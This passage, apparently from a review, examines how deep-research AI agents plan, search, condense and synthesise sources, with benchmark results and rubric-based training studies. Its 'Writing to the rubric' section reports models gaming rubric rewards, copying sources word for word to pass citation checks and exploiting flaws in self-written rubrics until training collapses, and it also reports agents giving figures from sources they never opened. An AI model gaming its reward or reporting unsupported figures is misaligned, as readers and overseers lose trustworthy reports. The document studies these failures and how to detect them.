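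Citation accuracy in their audit ranged from 40% to 80% across systems, and large fractions of the statements in deep research reports were unsupported. However, deep research modes were less overconfident and could be thorough in citing sources. The audit covered 2025 systems. For the 2026 systems, *ResearchRubrics* gives citation quality scores of 67.3 for Claude, 65.0 for LongCat, 64.4 for ChatGPT and 32.7 for Gemini. These scores reflect how many of the experts' citation requirements a report met, weighted by importance, so they are not accuracy rates. LongCat leads on analysis, but the Meituan team did not report results for the part of *DeepResearch Bench* that checks whether cited pages support the text.

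Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found that deep research answers to debate questions were highly one-sided. Accurate citations don't prevent this. A report on the four-day week could cite ten studies of firms that volunteered, describe each correctly, and recommend the change without mentioning the randomised trial. It might still score well on depth if it explained in detail how shorter hours raise output. Sometimes the evidence does clearly favour one side, but a reader can only tell if the report presents the opposing evidence and explains why it is weaker. A requirement to discuss the trial would expose the omission, but the requirements come from an expert's article and would only include the trial if the expert had discussed it.

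## Where synthesis fails inside an agent, and what improves it

A report on the four-day week can leave out the randomised trial for several reasons. The agent may never have searched for trials, or it may have seen this one in the search results without opening it. It may also have read the trial, condensed it to "no change in output" and lost the detail that researchers chose the firms by lot. A developer would have to fix a different part of the agent in each case.

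### How an agent loses the connection between sources

Many agents begin by planning. If the plan for the four-day-week question has sections on output, staff wellbeing and cost, it has no section for comparing how the studies chose their firms. Plans also leave out whole topics. In the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the Meituan team scored plans for coverage on a set of development tasks. Plans from a single planner scored 53.8%, and plans that combined proposals from three planners scored 60.5%.

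An agent can stop searching before it finds a study that would change its answer. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 look for errors in the records of two agents on 403 short-answer tasks. The agent running on GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 174 tasks, while the one running on MiroThinker-30B, an open model, did so on 18. However, the MiroThinker agent overlooked useful evidence in its own search results on 50 tasks, compared with 6 for the GPT-5-mini agent, as an agent that keeps searching has more evidence to overlook. Both agents also relied on short search extracts without opening the page, GPT-5-mini on 38 tasks and MiroThinker on 34. An extract about a trial might give its result but not its design.

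Faulty tool calls seem to matter less. On GAIA, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained an error, such as typing a web address into a search engine instead of opening the page, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps contained an error, and it answered 17% correctly. An agent can notice a failed call and retry it, but it gets no signal when it loses the connection between two studies.

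An agent that has read more than its model can take in at once has to condense it. According to Wang and colleagues, even a few hundred pages can exceed the limit, and a multi-agent run can retrieve more than 3,000. If those pages average 2,000 tokens, a model with room for 400,000 tokens has to drop or condense more than 90% of the 6 million retrieved. Wang and colleagues want the system to merge pages that partly repeat one another, without discarding anything that only one page contains, and to rank details by importance when every page is relevant. Ranking is especially hard for synthesis because the importance of a detail depends on the other sources. For example, the agent may leave out of its summary that the firms in the first study volunteered, because this looks minor until it reads the trial.

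In a multi-agent system, the agent that reads a page is often not the one that writes about it. Open Deep Research, for example, compresses findings in one stage and writes the report in another. Wang and colleagues think that such handovers make the reasoning drift, which would explain why single agents with web search had a high average consistency score (69.7). Their results for GPT-5 don't fit this explanation, because GPT-5 was slightly less consistent alone than in either of the two multi-agent systems that ran on it. However, handovers could still lose information without lowering the consistency score, because a report that omits why the volunteer study and the trial differ doesn't contradict itself.

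An agent can also keep all the right notes and still only list them in its report. Zhu and colleagues observed that when a model writes a whole report in one go, it tends to read like a collection of facts with little explanation.

### Errors in 200 research runs

Yu and colleagues also examined longer research tasks. They ran two agents, Open Deep Research (with GPT-5 as its backbone model) and Step-DeepResearch (with Step-3.5-Flash), on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. They then used GPT-5 to check the record of each run for three kinds of error.

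Goal drifting means that the agent gradually loses sight of the request. If the company asks about output and receives a report mostly about staff wellbeing, the agent has drifted. Ignoring the format the user asked for also counts.

Synthesis hallucination means that the report contains claims that the agent's retrieved sources don't support. In one run, the question was whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have a measurable economic effect on its region. The agent gave precise figures from several studies it had failed to open, including 18,377 jobs for one airport. These figures may be correct, since the model could have learned them in training, but the agent had no evidence for them.

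Neglected contradiction means the agent fails to reconcile conflicting sources, or relies too heavily on whichever it found first. For another airport, a search extract gave direct spending of $295 million, while the report gave $153 million and didn't mention the difference. The report also quoted two figures for jobs supported per departing seat, 0.0114 and 0.005. At those rates, 500,000 seats would support 5,700 or 2,500 jobs, but the report gave 1,560.

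Open Deep Research drifted in 51 runs, hallucinated in 25 and neglected contradictions in 10. For Step-DeepResearch, the counts were 7, 80 and 23. Many runs contained more than one error:

| Errors in the run | Open Deep Research | Step-DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 13 |
| Goal drifting only | 30 | 2 |
| Hallucination only | 5 | 60 |
| Neglected contradiction only | 0 | 3 |
| Hallucination and goal drifting | 11 | 2 |
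| Hallucination and neglected contradiction | 0 | 17 |
| Goal drifting and neglected contradiction | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 9 | 1 |

Goal drifting is mostly a failure to follow the request, so it is weak evidence about synthesis. Excluding runs whose only error was goal drifting, 26 of Open Deep Research's runs and 85 of Step-DeepResearch's contain an error in the use of evidence. In both systems, when an agent ignored a conflict between its sources, it had usually also made claims that no source supported.

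The gap between the two systems is hard to explain, because they differ in both backbone model and software. The judge was also the model behind Open Deep Research, and Yu and colleagues give no figure for how often it agreed with people. The two systems were much closer on the benchmark's own citation check, where Open Deep Research scored 0.468 and Step-DeepResearch scored 0.414.

The count of 25 hallucinations for Open Deep Research is probably too low. Wang and colleagues checked the same system's market analyses and found that dozens of citations per report didn't support the text. Their tasks were different, but it seems unlikely that three-quarters of the reports in the other study were free of unsupported claims. GPT-5 probably flagged only the more serious cases.

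A low count of neglected contradictions can result from careful comparison or from a narrow search, since an agent that never finds the randomised trial has no contradiction to neglect. A run without errors may also lack synthesis, because none of the three categories covers a report that accurately describes compatible sources but draws no conclusion from them.

### What training on short answers teaches

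Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For search agents, developers often use questions with one short answer, because a program can check the answer easily. The agent gets its reward for finding the fact, regardless of how it weighed the sources. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue in *DR Tulu* that training on short-answer questions doesn't extend to realistic research tasks with long answers.

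Their own results are mixed. On average over four benchmarks with long answers, two search agents trained on short questions, Search-R1 and ASearcher, scored 14.9 and 10.3, while Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with simple retrieval, scored 36.5. But Tongyi DeepResearch, whose training also aimed mainly at short answers, scored 50.0. These agents started from different models, and Tongyi is much larger than the other three. None of the search agents gave citations, and this formatting difference lowered their scores on one benchmark.

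Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same models in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, but used a simulated search system instead of the live web. The table shows overall scores on DeepResearch Bench from both teams. It includes two versions of DR Tulu, the agent that Shao and colleagues built from Qwen3-8B. One was trained only to imitate GPT-5's research runs, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning on long answers.

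| Model | Shao and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 18.2 | 38.7 |
| Search-R1 | 9.5 | 33.6 |
| WebExplorer, also trained on short answers | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 35.5 |

Search-R1 scored 24 points higher in the second test, so its very low score in the first probably depends a lot on the prompts and search tools. In the second test, short-answer training seems to have made little difference to reports. WebExplorer scored slightly below Qwen3-8B on reports, although it scored 16 points higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers.

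Some of this training may also carry over to report writing. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared Tongyi DeepResearch with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model of the same size, before any further training. Tongyi scored 34.4 for depth and the general model 29.9. Tongyi's lead was larger for comprehensiveness (39.5 to 33.8) and for following instructions (46.2 to 39.1). Training an agent to search may therefore improve its reports mainly by giving it more material. A cleaner test would be to train one copy of a model on short answers and another on long ones, then compare their reports.

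### Keeping evidence within reach

The original Deerflow crashed because its agents kept adding pages, notes and failed attempts until the text exceeded the model's limit. For Deerflow+, Wang and colleagues added a component that estimates the text's length before each model call, enforces a limit and reserves room for the reply. When the text is too long, the component cuts older material first. Agents that retrieve pages have to compress more than agents that write.

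The original system also listed its sources only at the end. Deerflow+ cites them in the text and checks that every citation matches one entry in the reference list. This makes claims easier to trace, but the check doesn't test whether the cited page supports the claim.

After these changes, Deerflow+ completed every task without exceeding the limit. Wang and colleagues also report better formatting and more retained evidence, which they illustrate with two reports on art history. They give no depth score for the original Deerflow, so Deerflow+'s high win rate doesn't show that the changes improved analysis. Cutting older material first could even harm analysis. If the agent reads the volunteer study early and the trial late, the details that explain the difference are among the first it cuts.

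Zhu and colleagues avoid much of this compression by storing the evidence in files. Their system, FS-Researcher, has one agent that searches and another that writes. The searching agent saves the pages it reads and takes notes with links to them. It also keeps an index that divides the question into topics, and revises this outline as it learns more. The writing agent has no web access. It opens the notes it needs, writes one section per session, and then checks the section against a list. One check is whether any part reads like a list of facts without telling the reader why they matter.

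The notes can also record how sources relate before writing begins. For a question about the world's ten strongest insurance companies, the agent created a folder for each company and another for notes comparing growth, dividends and reputation across companies. When Zhu and colleagues allowed ten rounds of research instead of five, saved sources rose only from 54 to 59, but notes rose from 75 to 98, and the new notes included more comparisons across sources.

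To find out which parts of the design helped, Zhu and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the scores on DeepResearch Bench with GPT-5 as the backbone model:

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.0 | 54.4 |
| Report written in one go | 47.1 | 45.6 |
| No task lists, and one flat file of notes | 48.4 | 46.5 |
| One agent searches and writes | 40.9 | 37.6 |

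Insight fell more than comprehensiveness every time. The version that wrote in one go is the most informative because it used the same notes as the full system, so poor searching can't explain its lower score. On this benchmark, a score of 54.4 means about 19% more marks for insight than the reference report, and 45.6 means about 16% fewer. *DeepSynth-Eval* likewise found that all four models scored higher when they wrote in stages.

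This is good evidence that the way an agent writes affects its analysis, with two reservations. Zhu and colleagues say they analysed the design on 10 randomly chosen questions, but the full system's scores are identical to its scores on all 100, so they may have compared results on different sets of questions. The version that wrote in one go also lacked the check after each section, so the check's question about why the facts matter may have helped as much as the shorter writing task.

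FS-Researcher scored 3.7 points higher than Open Deep Research for insight and 1.9 higher for comprehensiveness, with both running on GPT-5. It is also better at searching. It answered 68% of 100 BrowseComp questions correctly, while GPT-5 in its official research software answered 54.9%. Some of its advantage in reports therefore probably comes from better evidence.

### Training on rubrics

Developers can also change what the model learns, by using a model judge's rubric score as the reward. The three projects below use a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several reports on the same question, and the method compares each report's reward R with the rest of the group:

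advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes reports with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In *DR Tulu*, the rubric changes during training. A model first searches the web for the question and writes some permanent requirements. At each training step, it reads the agent's latest reports and search records and adds requirements that distinguish good reports from bad ones. Some of these reward useful new information, and others penalise bad habits. The system drops any added requirement on which every report gets the same score, and keeps those whose scores vary most.

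DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 after imitation training to 65.6 after reinforcement learning, according to Shao and colleagues. The gain was largest on a test of scientific literature that also scores citations (16.0 points) and smallest on DeepResearch Bench (6.4). These are overall scores, so they don't show how much of the gain was in analysis. When Mei and colleagues tested DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench, it scored 4.3 points lower after reinforcement learning than before. DR Tulu learned to choose among particular search tools, including one for academic papers, and may do worse without them. Mei and colleagues were also testing it as a rival to their own system.

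In one system, an agent researches the question before writing a rubric for it. The agent looks for relevant facts and common mistakes, then turns them into requirements that a judge can mark as met or unmet. The reward is the share of requirements that the report meets. Training on only 1,000 tasks with rubrics from GPT-5 raised the score on DeepResearch Bench from 39.4 to 43.0.

This gain is probably mostly in coverage. Mei and colleagues call the GPT-5 rubrics a "coverage reward". The rubrics average 24 requirements of about five words each. For a question about whether artificial turf can damage the lungs, one requirement is just a figure for how much air an adult breathes. In a separate experiment that varied rubric size, the largest rubrics gave the best average on research tasks (50.6, against 48.7 for the smallest), but the smallest gave the best results on expert exam questions (72.8,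 against 69.0 for the largest). Longer lists of requirements may teach a model to cover more without teaching it to reason better.

Lv and colleagues derive their rubrics from human preferences. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports and had three experts choose the better report in each pair. They then trained a model to write rubrics, with a reward of +1 when its rubric gave the experts' choice the higher score and −1 otherwise. On new pairs, the model's rubrics gave the experts' choice the higher score 65.7% of the time. A general rubric written by people did so 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing.

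They then used these rubrics to train research agents. The table shows DeepResearch Bench scores before and after training for both a simple search-and-write loop and a staged workflow that updates its notes, plan and draft as it reads.

| Model and workflow | Comprehensiveness | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, simple loop | 33.8 → 38.5 | 29.9 → 37.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, simple loop | 39.5 → 43.4 | 34.4 → 42.5 |
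| Tongyi DeepResearch, staged workflow | 38.9 → 48.3 | 38.5 → 48.1 |

Depth improved about twice as much as comprehensiveness in the simple loop, and both rose by more than 9 points in the staged workflow. This is the clearest evidence among the three projects that training on rubrics can improve analysis as well as coverage. The choice of rubric mattered greatly. When Lv and colleagues trained the same staged agent on rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without learning from the experts, its depth rose only from 38.5 to 39.7.

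Before any training, moving Tongyi from the simple loop to the staged workflow had already raised depth by 4.1 points and slightly lowered comprehensiveness. As with FS-Researcher, reorganising the work seems to have helped the agent do more with what it found.

However, the rubric writer may have learned little from the experts' preferences about the difference between collection and synthesis. Lv and colleagues removed reports that merely aggregated information without coherent reasoning before the experts saw any. The experts then chose among the rest by usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the request.

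### Writing to the rubric

A model that trains on a rubric learns whatever raises its score. Suppose a rubric for a report on the four-day week has 20 equally weighted requirements, of which 19 are facts and one is an explanation of why the studies disagree. A report with 13 of the facts and no explanation scores 65%. A report with 11 facts and the explanation scores 60%, so training favours the report that only collects facts. A high enough weight for the explanation would reverse this, and both *DR Tulu* and Lv and colleagues allow weights.

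Weights don't help if no report in the group contains the explanation. All the reports then score zero on that requirement, so it doesn't distinguish between them and the model learns nothing from it. The system in *DR Tulu* would also drop such a requirement if it had been added during training. This kind of training is much better at strengthening synthesis that a model already produces occasionally than at teaching synthesis it never attempts.

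Mei and colleagues describe a case in which the form of the rubric affected how a model wrote. Two versions of their agent made the same searches for a medical question. The version trained on short requirements picked out drug names and cut-off values for lung function. The version trained on longer requirements wrote a narrative that missed several of these items, and the first version scored higher because it had collected more of them.

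Rewards for citations can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies its sources word for word, because a copied sentence is certain to match the page it cites. Unlike a fixed rubric, their changing rubric can add a penalty once this habit appears, but only if the model that writes the rubric detects it.

Mei and colleagues also tested what happens when a model writes the rubrics for its own training. Each round produced a new model, which wrote the rubrics for the next round. The smallest version still did well after three rounds. They deliberately trained a larger model for longer, and its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round. Training broke down completely in the fifth. Each model had learned to exploit flaws in its rubrics and then carried those flaws into the rubrics it wrote for the next round.

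They found a warning sign one round before the collapse. As the model exploits its rubrics, more of its reports score either zero or nearly full marks. If P is the share of such extreme scores in a round, they recommend stopping when:

P > max(0.15, 2 × P in the previous round)

For the larger model, P was 0.096, 0.054 and 0.195 in the first three rounds, so the rule would have stopped training at the third.

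The benchmarks may not reveal milder cases, because they too use model judges and lists of criteria. An agent that has learned to satisfy such judges could score higher without giving readers better analysis. Mei and colleagues report some evidence against a simple version of this worry. They trained one agent on requirements taken partly from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, and it scored 73.2 on that benchmark. The agent trained on GPT-5's rubrics scored 73.7, so training on the benchmark's own kind of requirement gave no advantage. Experts could better test whether the analysis improved by comparing reports from before and after training without knowing which was which.

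### Researching and editing by section

In the Meituan team's LongCat system, the same agent researches and writes each section. Several planners first search independently, and other agents merge their proposals, look for gaps and revise the plan. Each researcher then receives the whole plan and one section, which it writes from the pages it has read rather than from another agent's summary. Software joins the sections, a global editor reads the complete draft and decides what to change, and local editors revise the individual sections.

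The team tested the workflow with an older LongCat model. The model met 33.1% of the requirements in *DeepResearch Bench II* when it searched and then wrote the report directly, and 48.7% when it used the new workflow. Replacing the older model with the current one added less than three points. The workflow therefore raised the score much more than the newer model did, though it also uses many more agents and probably more computing.

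Most of the workflow's gain can't have come from better analysis. Fewer than a fifth of the requirements concern analysis, so even a rise of 40 percentage points on those would have added less than 8 points to the overall score, which rose by more than 15. The agent must have recalled many more facts. LongCat's large lead over commercial products on analysis suggests that the complete system does analyse better, but it doesn't show whether the workflow or the model is responsible.

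The team also removed parts of the workflow on smaller sets of tasks:

| Version | *DeepResearch Bench II* | *ResearchRubrics* |
|---|---|---|
| Full workflow | 48.7 | 79.1 |
| Simpler planning | 44.7 | 74.5 |
| One researcher for the whole report | 45.6 | 78.5 |
| No editing | 48.6 | 78.0 |

Planning mattered most. Editing is the stage at which an agent could relate findings from different sections, but it added only 0.08 points on *DeepResearch Bench II* and about one point on *ResearchRubrics*. Three rounds of editing by a stronger editor, which could also see extracts from the sources, added 2.5 points on *DeepResearch Bench II* and 0.1 points on *ResearchRubrics*. The team doesn't claim that these differences are statistically significant.

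An example from a report on investment portfolios helps explain why editing added so little. Two researchers had both described a 1992 study by the economists Fama and French, one as evidence against an older theory and the other as the basis for a newer one. The global editor assigned the full account to the section on the newer theory and a brief mention to the other section. This removed a repetition, but the drafts already contained the link between the two theories.

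The ordinary editors can use only facts and citations from the draft. If the section on volunteer firms reports the 5% gain but not how the firms joined the study, an editor who compares it with the trial can't recover the explanation for the gain. The plan also stays fixed once the researchers start work. A researcher who reads the trial and suspects that selection explains the gain can say so in their own section, but can't send the researcher on volunteer firms back to check.
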